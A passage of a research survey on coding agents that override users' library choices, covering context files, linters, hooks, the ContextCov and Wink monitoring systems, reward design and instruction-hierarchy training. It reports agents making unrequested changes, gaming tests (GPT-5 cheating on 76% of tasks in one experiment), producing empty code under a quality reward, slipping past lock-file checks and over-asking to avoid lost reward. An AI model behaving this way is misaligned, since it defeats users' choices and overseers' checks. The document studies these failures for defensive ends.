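| Separate files to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Khatri calculates that the experiment would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The near misses are more informative. In one task, the program needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that reacted only after a failure. A general guide to the project's conventions would not have prevented this design mistake.

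### Why following rules and solving tasks are separate

Tests check only what a program does, so an agent can pass them with the wrong library, or use the right library and still get the retry logic wrong. In *ContextCov*, GPT-5.2 attempted 300 repair tasks with a context file in its prompt, and automatic checks then looked for broken rules. The results show that passing tests and following the rules are only loosely related.

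| | Solved the task | Did not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| No broken rules found | 110 | 91 |
| At least one broken rule | 49 | 50 |

The agent solved 55% of the tasks in which it broke no rules and 49% of those in which it broke at least one. Of the 159 working solutions, 49 (31%) broke a rule. A team that judges its context file by how many tasks the agent solves could therefore discard a file that prevents overrides. A better test is to compare override rates with and without the file.

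In Khatri's experiment, one project's file changed an agent's behaviour without improving its results. The file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt with the file in its prompt and 3.7 times without it. This was an exploratory finding from a few tasks.

### Badly written and outdated instructions

In June 2026, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, catalogued six common mistakes. They drew the list from 14 online articles and looked for the mistakes in context files from 100 popular projects. The three most common were:

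| Mistake | Meaning | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Lint Leakage | The file repeats rules that a linter or formatter already checks | 62% |
| Context Bloat | The file is too long, with a threshold of 200 lines | 42% |
| Skill Leakage | The file includes instructions that only occasional tasks need | 35% |

The other three are contradictory instructions, references to documents with no explanation of when to read them, and automatically generated files that nobody has revised.

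The catalogue shows how common these habits are, but not how much harm they do. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested two of them, long files and contradictory instructions, in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The context file told the agent to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`, which it never did without the instruction. Compliance was between 60% and 68% for files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines, with no statistically significant difference. A contradictory instruction in a second file made no difference either. These results cast doubt on Anthropic's warning that longer files reduce compliance. But McMillan tested a single easy rule, and compliance might be different in a file with a hundred competing rules.

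Lint Leakage is clearly wasteful when a formatter can fix the code automatically. The httpx entry also repeats a Ruff check, but the repetition is useful here because Ruff's check doesn't show the agent that `fetch_page` exists or what to do with the old file.

A clear rule can still be wrong about the project. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, November 2026) compared context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code. Only about 2.2% of the files' statements about where to find things were wrong. But of 184 rules about which code may import what, the existing code already broke at least 33 (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of those 33 cases, all the imports that broke the rule were older than the project's first context file.

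Some of these rules described a goal that the code had not yet met. One project banned MUI, a library of interface components, and said it was removing the library from its code. The code had 132 MUI imports when the developers wrote the rule and 74 when the study ended. When the instructions and the code disagree like this, an agent may copy the old code, or it may rewrite code that works, as Codex did in a quarter of its runs in Xu and Wu's experiment. Ghimire and Damian advise developers to mark which rules are goals and to enforce the important ones with a linter. The study confirmed only 14 new violations among 7,480 later commits, too few to show whether agents cause more of them than people do.

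### Falling compliance in long sessions

McMillan also found that the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote in a session. At that rate, compliance of 70% on one function would drop to about 57% ten functions later.

The average hides large differences between tasks. When the agent built an analytics page, compliance in the files for individual parts of the page fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards. When it added a login system, compliance didn't decline steadily. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs an independent test. Users still have reason to check the later parts of a long session more carefully. Splitting the work into shorter sessions might also help, but McMillan didn't test that.

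### Linters, locked dependencies and hooks

A linter applies the same check to all the code written in a session. Ruff can reject an import of `requests` in the weather project, and ESLint's `no-restricted-imports` rule can do the same kind of check in JavaScript projects. Maintainers can configure their project to block any pull request that fails the check.

A list of banned libraries won't stop an agent from choosing one that isn't on it. A stricter rule bans httpx itself everywhere except `fetch.py`. If an agent writes its own version of `fetch_page` elsewhere, it gets an error because that version has to import httpx. This works for functions that wrap a particular library, but not for ordinary logic such as averaging temperatures. Most false alarms will come from legitimate exceptions that nobody has recorded.

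A lock file can also act as a check. If the automated tests install only the packages in the lock file, code that imports any other package will fail when the tests run it. The command `uv sync --locked` also stops with an error if the lock file doesn't match the project's dependency list. However, an agent can pass both checks by adding a package such as `requests` to both files. The project should therefore require a person to approve changes to either file, which maintainers on GitHub can do by naming "code owners". Even then, the agent can use a module that comes with Python, or a library installed as another package's dependency, without changing either file.

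A maintainer can catch a problem before the pull request with a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. One hook could run Ruff after every edit, and another could block `pip install requests`. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as guidance and recommends hooks for anything that must happen regardless of what the model decides. Hooks are also becoming more alike across products. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses and found that Codex had copied Claude Code's hook names exactly.

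### ContextCov: turning instructions into checks

Writing a check for every rule by hand takes time. *ContextCov* describes a system that does much of this automatically. It splits a context file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't become a rule for the whole project. A language model then rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense by itself and sorts it by the kind of check it needs:

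- For rules about commands, a small program intercepts the command and blocks it if it breaks the rule.
- For rules about code, a program searches the code's structure for forbidden patterns.
- For rules about how parts of a project depend on each other, a program maps the imports.
- For rules that require judgment, a language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

When a check fails, the agent receives the rule and the location of the problem and can try again, for up to five rounds. The system applies ambiguous rules in their strictest sense. For example, the rule "Use pnpm" (a JavaScript package manager) blocks three rival tools throughout the project, even if the maintainer meant only one folder.

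The experiment covered 12 Python projects that had no context files, so a model wrote the files from the projects' documentation and settings. The experiment included reviews by a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, as well as ContextCov's feedback.

| Feedback to GPT-5.2 | No broken rules found | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the context file | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Review by Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.3% | 52.3% |
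| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The 88.3% is probably too high, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and scored the result. If a check implemented a rule incorrectly, the agent could pass the check and still break the rule. People examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code and judged about 83% to be real, so roughly one in six was a false alarm. The rise in solved tasks is better evidence that the checks didn't hinder the agent, since the projects' own tests measured it.

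*ContextCov* distinguishes two reasons agents break written rules. In an omission, the agent pays no attention to the instruction. In an override, the agent gives priority to patterns common in the nearby code or to finishing the task quickly. This is a narrower meaning of "override" than the one used so far. A reminder may fix an omission. If the surrounding code contradicts the rule, the maintainer may also need to clean up that code or explain the exception. Neither is the same as familiarity bias, because a pattern can be common in one project and rare elsewhere. The experiment didn't measure how often each reason applied.

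### Wink: correcting agents as they work

ContextCov depends on written rules, but in many overrides the agent departs from what the user has just typed. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that checks for these departures. Every few steps, a second model reads the session so far and looks for signs of trouble. If it finds any, it adds a correction, hidden from the user, to the agent's prompt. In one case, the user had asked the agent to run a particular code-review tool, but the agent started reviewing the code itself. After the correction, it ran the tool.

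In nearly 43,000 agent runs at Meta, the team's classifier flagged failures to follow instructions in 16.0% and unrequested changes in 6.6%. The rate of unrequested changes was 5.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6% with Sonnet 4.5. Replacing a library without being asked would count as an unrequested change, but the team didn't count such cases separately.

In runs with a single correction, the agent recovered from 88% of its departures from the request. There was no comparison group, so some agents might have recovered without the correction. Another model judged each recovery by whether the agent stopped the behaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps. An agent that had already replaced httpx could perhaps meet that standard without switching back.

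Two comparisons with uncorrected agents showed smaller effects. Wink detected problems in 15.1% of its checks when it corrected the agent and in 18.6% when it only observed. In a 15-day trial on live traffic, engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session with Wink switched on. In a sample of failed corrections, the most common reason for failure was that the agent had ignored the correction (37%).

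### Comparing the options

| Method | Main cost | What it covers | False alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context file | Up to about 20% more per task | Any choice someone can describe | None | Whatever the agent ignores |
| Import linter | A few lines of settings | Replaced libraries and second libraries | Exceptions nobody recorded | Unlisted libraries and most rewritten functions |
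| Lock file with human approval | A person's time for every update | New packages and changed versions | Legitimate updates | Installed packages, built-in modules and rewritten functions |
| ContextCov | About 29% more time per task | Written rules | About 17% of alarms in one sample | Choices nobody wrote down |
| Wink | A second model in every session | Departures from the request | Up to about 20%, by the team's minimum standard | Project rules that don't come up in the session |

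For a small project like the weather program, a short context entry, an import rule and approval for new dependencies would catch most cases where an agent replaces or duplicates a library, and they take little effort to set up. Systems like ContextCov are better suited to projects with many written conventions or with agents that work unattended. The maintainer should run any new check on the existing code first, because a check that raises hundreds of alarms there is probably too broad or enforces a goal the project hasn't reached.

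Rewritten functions are the hardest to catch because the duplicate can pass the tests, use approved libraries and break no written rule. Listing the project's main shared functions in the context file can help, since a short list like this increased reuse in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. Reviewers still need to search for duplicates, particularly when an agent adds a long new function for a job the project already does.

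## Training models to defer to local choices

Context files and linters protect a user's choices one project at a time. A model's developer could instead train the model to respect local choices in every project, though careless training could teach it to override them. No published study appears to have trained a coding agent specifically to keep using the library a user has chosen, but several from 2025 and 2026 tested related methods.

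### How a test-only reward favours the familiar library

Developers improve coding agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. Rewards for software tasks mostly come from running the code, according to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026). The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models whose only positive reward for changes to repositories came from the project's own tests.

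Suppose, with invented figures, that the weather project's retry passes its tests 90% of the time when the agent uses requests and 70% of the time when it uses httpx. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average rewards are 0.9 and 0.7. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with its group's average. If half the attempts use each library, that average is 0.8, so attempts using requests average 0.1 above it and attempts using httpx average 0.1 below. Training then shifts the model towards requests, although the user chose httpx.

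Some test suites catch the switch by accident, but a developer can't rely on this. For example, a test may replace `httpx.get` with a fake version that needs no internet connection, and code that calls `requests` instead would fail.

A more dependable fix is to subtract a penalty from every attempt that switches libraries without being asked. If switching earns 0.9 on average and keeping httpx earns 0.7, the penalty must exceed 0.2 for keeping httpx to earn more. If httpx passes only 10% of the time, the penalty must exceed 0.8, and the model then learns to deliver code that usually fails. It would be better to reward the agent for leaving the library alone and either reporting the problem or asking. The table uses a penalty of 0.6 and a reward of 0.4 for reporting or asking.

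| Response | Average reward if httpx passes 70% | Average reward if httpx passes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to requests unasked | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Write the retry with httpx | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Report the problem or ask | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The agent now gets the most reward by using httpx when it can and speaking up when it can't. With this penalty, that holds only if the reward for speaking up is between 0.3 and 0.7. Below 0.3, the agent would get more reward by switching libraries without being asked when httpx usually fails. Above 0.7, it would get more by speaking up every time.

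### When the agent rarely tries the user's library

A penalty works only if some attempts use httpx. If every attempt in a group switches away from it, they all lose the same amount, so comparing them doesn't train the model to use httpx.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with small models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opened a chest, but after two failures a hammer was the better choice. When the original training data showed the switch to the hammer in one in 23 such decisions, reinforcement learning with small groups taught it in 9 of 10 runs. When the data showed it in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs learned it, and the models became even less likely to try the hammer.

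The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. A run had an even chance of learning the switch with about 35 such groups, and a 90% chance with about 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

Suppose a model uses httpx in 1% of attempts and 70% of those pass. A group of eight attempts then has a 5.5% chance of including a successful use of httpx (1 − 0.993⁸), so training would need about 640 groups to produce 35 successes. That threshold could be very different for a real coding agent, since the largest model in the study had only 85 million parameters. A developer could make successes more frequent by starting with projects in which several files already use httpx, because those examples make the agent more likely to try it.

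Reinforcement learning did more than strengthen old habits. When the models already tried both tools often enough, it made them use the hammer less after one failure, when the key was still the better choice, and more after two failures.

### Designing tasks that require attention to the project

Training only on httpx projects could replace a preference for requests with a preference for httpx. To avoid this, the developer can build several copies of each task and randomly choose which library each copy uses, much as Xu and Wu reversed the conventions across their test projects. The training set also needs tasks that leave the choice of library open and tasks where the user requests a new library, or the model may learn never to change libraries.

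A second design uses invented or renamed libraries. If the training program gives a library's functions new names in every task, the model can't memorise them and can succeed only by reading the project. Training on one private library instead makes that library more familiar to the model. In *To See is Not to Master*, such training raised a Qwen model's success rate on one benchmark from 16.04% to 35.61%, while training on the library's source code alone reduced it to 2.41%. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) similarly found that training on examples built from unfamiliar code worked better than looking up relevant code when needed. These methods can reduce overrides that happen because the model is bad at using a library, but they don't teach deference in general.

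The developer can also train on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from each pair by reducing

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*g*)/π₀(*g*)) − log(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*))])

*g* is the preferred response and *b* the rejected one. π is a response's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, β controls the size of the changes, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose both responses contain the same retry logic, written with httpx in *g* and requests in *b*. The probabilities of any text before their first difference cancel out, so the training acts on the choice of library and what follows it. If the httpx version also had more comments, the model might learn to write more comments instead.

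A matching pair should reverse the preference in a project that uses the requests library. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs that isolate one feature to correct reward models, which score responses during training. These models tended to give higher scores for features such as length and flattery. The extra pairs reduced their average disagreement with human preferences by 6.9%. The experiment covered ordinary text, not code.

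Finally, programs that check project rules can supply part of the reward. The checks that He, Zhang and colleagues wrote for 121 coding tasks could be used this way, as could those generated by *ContextCov*. But a model should be rewarded for following rules only if its code also works. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes a system that was rewarded for quality alone and learned to produce empty code or comments.

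*Anchor* (2026) has a formula that prevents an agent from making up for a broken rule with good work elsewhere. It was written for tasks in business software. Unless a serious fault sets the reward to zero, the reward *R* is

- *R* = 0.25*c* if the agent breaks any constraint
- *R* = 0.25*c* + 0.60*o* + 0.15*h* if it satisfies them all

The three scores run from 0 to 100. *c* is the percentage of applicable constraints satisfied, *o* measures the quality of the solution, and *h* covers things such as documentation. An agent that satisfies three of four constraints gets 18.75 points however good its solution is. If "keep the project's library" were a constraint, switching libraries would sharply lower the agent's score. A false alarm from a faulty check, like some of those in *ContextCov*, would lower it too.

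### Training models to rank conflicting instructions

Three studies trained models to follow a higher-priority instruction when a lower-priority one conflicts with it.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), from OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train a model to follow simple rules, such as "Output must be valid JSON". A second model wrote messages designed to make the model in training break the rule, and a Python program checked the answer. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran et al., 2025) also used rules that a program could check, and half of its 7,192 examples contained conflicting instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO) on 9,544 pairs of responses. Each prompt contained two instructions that told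 the model to process each other's text, and the preferred response followed the one with higher priority. Swapping the instructions' positions reversed which response was preferred.

| Study and model | Result when instructions conflicted | General skill |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-5-Mini | 84.1% to 94.1%, average of 16 tests | Science and maths steady; wins against an older model in chat fell from 71% to 66% |
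| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 46.5% to 63.5% | Almost unchanged |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | Up 34.3 points | Average up 1.7 points |
| Chen and colleagues, Gemma4-12B-it | Up 19.4 points | Average down 1.1 points |

The gains are hard to compare because the tests differ and because Chen and colleagues divide each model's score under conflict by its score without conflict, so their points are not percentages of correct answers. Stronger models may have less to gain. The largest model Zheng and colleagues trained, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved only from 91.0% to 92.5%.

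Guo and colleagues also found that training needs harmless tasks that appear to contain a conflict. Without them, the model refused more often, and its helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. For coding agents, the equivalent would be tasks where the user really does want a new library.

None of these experiments tested library or convention choices, but they suggest a way to train an agent to keep following a context file when a comment contradicts it. When an agent replaces httpx, however, the user's choice usually competes with the model's habit rather than another instruction. Coding projects can also have many levels of instruction, such as personal, project and folder files. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), the best of 13 models scored 42.7% on prompts with many priority levels.

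### Training models to rely on supplied information

The conflict with a model's training is more direct when the model has to use a newer version of a library than the one it learned. For *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) built about 2,000 examples from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy and pandas. In each example, the model was given a description of a change and had to rewrite old code for the new version. GPT-4 wrote the old and new code, and human experts reviewed it.

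The reward measured how closely the model's code matched the expected code, with a penalty for invalid syntax or the wrong format. The team chose this over a test-based reward because it wanted to train the model to switch to the new version. The evaluation used different tasks, in which the model had to solve programming problems using invented changes to real libraries. The prompt described these changes.

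| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Problems solved with the changed libraries | General coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| After reinforcement learning (best version) | 78.7% | 81.7% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's use of the supplied information with a small loss of general skill. Fine-tuning improved it little and reduced general skill by almost 14 points. With a second model, DeepSeek-Coder, the best gain was only 4.5 points.

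Partial credit also helped. With one training method, rewarding close matches raised the success rate by 7.4 points, while rewarding only exact matches raised it by 1.1. The team thinks this is probably because when no attempt in a group matches exactly, all of them often receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. An agent that never tries httpx has a similar problem.

Although *ReCode* tested changes within libraries rather than choices between them, an agent that has learned to trust the prompt over its memory might also keep httpx more often. *SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) trained a model to prefer answers based on the supplied text. This improved the model's use of that text by 6.2% over the best earlier method, but it was tested only on questions outside programming. Unlike activation steering, this kind of training needs no intervention while the model writes.

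### Rewarding conventions as well as working code

A test-only reward treats all passing attempts alike, even if one rewrites half the project. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, changed this for MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model from Xiaomi. A second model inspects all attempts at a task and ranks the passing ones on five criteria. Consistency with the codebase, which includes reuse of existing functions, counts for 10% of the initial ranking. An attempt must also score at least four out of five on every criterion to reach the top tier.

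Training then moves credit from the weaker passing attempts to the better ones. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, and each starts with 0.5 units of credit. Three use httpx and keep full weight. The fourth has moved the project to requests, and the grader reduces its weight to 0.2 because the user didn't request the rewrite. After rescaling to keep the total at 2, each httpx attempt gets 0.625 and the rewrite gets 0.125. The rewrite's credit is positive, so training can still make it more probable. If all the passing attempts had moved to requests and the grader had ranked them equally, their credit would be unchanged.

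After 28 training steps, the model solved 62.2% of tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 50.2% for a model trained with test rewards alone. Much of that gap came from a drop in the comparison model's score, which had been 58.5% eight steps earlier. On 30 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 rated the overall quality of the new method's work 4.03 out of 5 and the comparison's 3.70, using the same five criteria as the reward. The improvement was clearest in precision, keeping changes small and avoiding side effects. Consistency was also one of the criteria, but Dong, Zhao and colleagues report no separate gain for it.

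Before reinforcement learning began, the Laguna developers instead generated rules for each coding task, such as limits on which tools the agent could use, and trained the model on sessions that followed them. They found that without this step, reinforcement learning tended to erase the model's ability to follow such rules. They report that the model solved more tasks and followed the rules more often, but they give no figures. The rules resemble instructions in a context file, but the tests did not cover choices that are visible only in code.

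*SWE-TRACE* (2026) generates a more detailed list of criteria for each task, which can include preserving something the code relies on. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a model that scores such lists to select training examples, but left its use in reinforcement learning to future work. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no well-documented study that used a reward model for readability or maintainability in reinforcement learning and measured the results independently.

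### Learning from developers' corrections

Users' reactions could help train agents to defer to local choices, because some users will undo an unwanted switch. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on such reactions. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after checking that it doesn't do worse on standard tests. In a live-traffic comparison with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor didn't report library changes separately.

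This reward could also reinforce overrides that nobody notices. If users of a coding product accept replaced services as readily as the participants in Zhang and colleagues' test did, these edits would stay in the code and count as successes.

Developers' past edits are another source of data. *NES* (2025) trained small models on developers' editing histories to predict their next edit, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for irrelevant suggestions. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) used 53,600 edits to AI-generated code and put all of each developer's edits in either the training set or the test set. It left out cases where the developer deleted all of the generated code, which may include some of the clearest rejections. Neither study examined library or convention choices separately.

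A user's correction may also apply only to the project where they made it. A model trained on thousands of edits that replace `requests` with `httpx` could learn to prefer `httpx` everywhere, so the training examples should include the project files that show why each correction was right. *TellOnce* (2026) avoids this problem by turning each user's corrections into rules with a defined scope, without changing the model.

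### When deference goes too far

An agent defers too much if it follows a local choice without raising a serious problem, or copies a defect as though it were a convention. Suppose every httpx call in the weather project includes `verify=False`, which turns off the check that a website is genuine. The agent should keep using httpx, but it shouldn't copy the setting without comment. A reward for similarity to the existing code would encourage it to copy the setting anyway.

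*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) measures this kind of copying by comparing versions of a repository that differ only in whether related code is secure. If the agent writes secure code less often where the related code is insecure, it is propagating vulnerabilities. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) calls code "correct but exploitable" if it passes every functional test but fails when the researchers attack it.

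The agent may also satisfy a check but defeat its purpose, for example by importing httpx and then fetching the page with something else. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model can also learn to split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment where the tests contradicted the task, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one part of it. Developers can make cheating harder by running the checks from a copy that the agent can't edit, and by confirming that httpx handled the request. They should also remove tasks whose tests don't match the instructions, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) does with an automated reviewer.

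Rewarding obedience can also make an agent keep quiet about real problems or make changes that nobody needs. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) studied agents that kept editing code when no change was warranted, and noted that most benchmarks don't reward an agent for leaving code alone. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that nothing it tested, including quoting the project's policy, made agents withdraw contributions the project had banned. The researchers suspect that training never rewards agents for stopping.

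But rewarding every question can teach a model to ask instead of edit. Cursor's Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor changed the reward. Questions should therefore earn reward only in tasks where the developer has deliberately included a good reason to ask.

### A held-out test with separate scores

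A test of the trained model should use projects, libraries and kinds of convention that were absent from training. If the training tasks covered web libraries, the test could cover databases and error handling. The test should also include some tasks where following the local choice is right and others where it isn't enough.

| Test task | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The local choice is sound, and is popular in one copy and rare in the other | Follow it without objecting |
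| The library has a known flaw that this task doesn't make worse | Follow the choice and report the flaw |
| The library can't do the job | Leave it in place, and report the problem or ask |
| Existing code has a security fault | Keep the library, report the fault and don't copy it |
| The program already does what the user wants | Say so and change nothing |
| The choice is open, or the user requests a new library | Choose or change the library |

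The tester should report these measures separately:

- **Deference:** the share of runs that kept the local choice, counting only tasks where that was possible and right.
- **Task success:** the share of runs that passed hidden tests, leaving out tasks that the local library can't do.
- **Justified objections:** the share of runs with a planted problem in which the agent identified it in its message to the user.
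- **False objections:** the share of runs with a sound local choice in which the agent objected or stopped to ask.

A program can measure the first two. People should check at least a sample of the objections, since an agent could mention a flaw so vaguely that the user wouldn't understand it. *XYEval* (2026) suggests a harder version, in which a simulated user insists on a fix that won't help and backs down only after the agent has fully explained why.

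The results below are invented.

| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 70% | 98% | 94% |
| Task success | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Justified objections | 40% | 17% | 76% |
| False objections | 5% | 1% | 6% |

The first three scores average 65% both before training and for model A, so a single average would not show that model A now defers much more often and is much less likely to report a problem. Model B defers almost as often as model A and reports most of the planted problems. Both models lose five points of task success, perhaps because they now use libraries they handle less well. The tester can check this by telling the original model to use the local library. If its success rate also falls to about 80%, the training probably hasn't damaged the models' general skill.

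## Judging whether AI narrows the choice of software technologies

An agent that always defers would keep httpx in the weather project, but it could still start every new project with requests. If enough agents did that, fewer projects would adopt httpx, and later models would learn from even less httpx code. Some researchers think AI could narrow the range of software in use this way. They have good evidence that models struggle with rare tools, but much less evidence that this changes which tools people use.

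### The feedback argument

According to InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* (2026), Andrea Griffiths, a developer advocate at GitHub, describes a "convenience loop" in which AI makes a technology easy to use, more developers choose it, their code becomes training data, and models get even better at it. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* presents the growth of the language TypeScript as evidence that this is already happening.

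The argument has four links, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Models do better with popular tools | Success rates for tools of different popularity on equally hard tasks |
| Users adopt the tools that models handle well | Developers' choices with and without AI, or before and after models improve at one tool |
| More public code then uses those tools | The tools in agent-written code compared with those in code that people write |
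| Later models learn from that code | Models trained on different mixtures of code, or a record of what their developers used |

A coding agent can shorten the loop by picking a tool before the user has considered any. Overrides can also contribute to the loop when they move a project from a rare library to a common one. But in the test by Zhang and colleagues, models replaced the user's service in only about 2% of responses, so agents' choices in new projects probably matter more.

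### Success rates in common and rare languages

The first link has the most evidence. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site that automatically grades programming exercises. Each model had one attempt at every problem in each of nine languages. The table shows results for three of the models in five of the languages.

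| Language | GitHub projects with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.81% | 67.92% | 41.98% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.82% | 50.22% | 39.22% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.24% | 51.81% | 24.05% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.31% | 1.26% | 1.16% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.82% | 17.10% | 1.99% |

A language's popularity seems to affect how well models do in it, but success doesn't fall in proportion to popularity. Rust has about a fifth as many popular projects as Python, yet DeepSeek-V3, the best model, solved only nine percentage points fewer problems in it. Success drops steeply in Erlang and Racket, and four of the five models did better in Racket than in Erlang, although Racket is rarer. Gaps like these might drive the rarest languages out of use but have little effect on competition between Python, Go and Rust. The paper reports an average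 gap of 44.8 points between DeepSeek-V3's results in the five most popular languages and the other four, but the success rates in the paper give a gap of 28.

Most failures in Erlang and Racket were compile errors, meaning the code broke the language's rules and never ran. Compile errors made up 95% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures in Erlang. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models were trained on too little of these languages to learn the basics.

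The submission format may explain some of these errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had 744 compile errors in C++ and 739 in Java, two languages it handles well. It had no compile errors in Python or JavaScript, but had about as many crashes (726 and 781). Wrong function names could produce this pattern, because code that doesn't use the name LeetCode expects would fail to compile in C++ or Java and crash in Python or JavaScript. But the model had 2,824 compile errors in Erlang, so a general problem of this kind would explain only about a quarter of them. An agent that could run its code might have fixed many of the rest.

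Gu and colleagues also had AI coding tools build whole applications, helping only by pasting in error messages. The tools were Cursor and CodeBuddy, both running Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5. For 17 ordinary applications, such as a ticket-booking system, the tools often succeeded within three attempts on established stacks (sets of frameworks that work together). On a newer stack of SolidJS and Actix, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked. In eight further projects, the tools typically needed one or two corrections on mainstream stacks and often needed five to ten on niche ones.

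The figures for those eight projects are hard to interpret. In the results, option A counts as the mainstream stack and option C as the niche one, but in the prompt for one project, option A uses Rust and option C uses Python. Newer frameworks may also be harder for both people and models to use. Gu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated AI's effect on adoption, which they call "an open empirical question".

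### Results on rare languages from 2026

All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* evaluated newer ones in July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 problems, as agents that could run each problem's tests. Success rates hardly differed between Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, except that the small model Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml. But on the same problems, agents produced 28% to 69% more tokens in OCaml than in Python.

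OCaml is rare in public code. One large collection has about 200 gigabytes of Python, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. Even with a language this rare, capable agents mostly just cost more to run, which a team might accept if the language suits the project. But the problems were short exercises. Real projects depend more on outside libraries, and agents have fewer examples of a rare language's libraries to learn from.

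The penalty is much larger for languages that models weren't trained on. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested four models on a difficult set of tasks. The models solved 59% to 89% of the tasks in common languages, 27% to 84% in rare ones and 0% to 1% in languages missing from their training data.

A new language starts in that last group. *CangjieBench* (2026) points out that Lua and R, which researchers often use as examples of rare languages, have long histories and still appear in training data. Good results in them therefore don't show that a model could handle a new language.

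### How a small lead can become permanent

In economics, a technology has increasing returns if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, analysed what happens when two such technologies compete. His example is an island where drivers can use either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone ends up driving on it, even if the other side would have been better.

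His model can be applied to web libraries. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of new developers prefer requests, half prefer httpx, and they arrive in random order. Each gets 10 extra units of benefit from the library they prefer. Every existing user of a library adds 0.1 units to its benefit for the next developer, through more tutorials or better AI support. If requests leads by *d* users, a developer who prefers httpx will still choose requests when

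0.1 × *d* > 10

Once requests leads httpx by more than 100, everyone chooses requests. Before that, the lead moves up or down by one at random, so one library gets 100 ahead after about 100² = 10,000 choices on average. If AI doubled the benefit that each user adds, a lead of 50 would be enough, which takes only about 2,500 choices.

Arthur assumes that developers keep the technology they choose and judge it only by its current benefits. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he adds that expectations can make lock-in worse. If developers expect httpx to fade, for example, they have another reason to avoid it.

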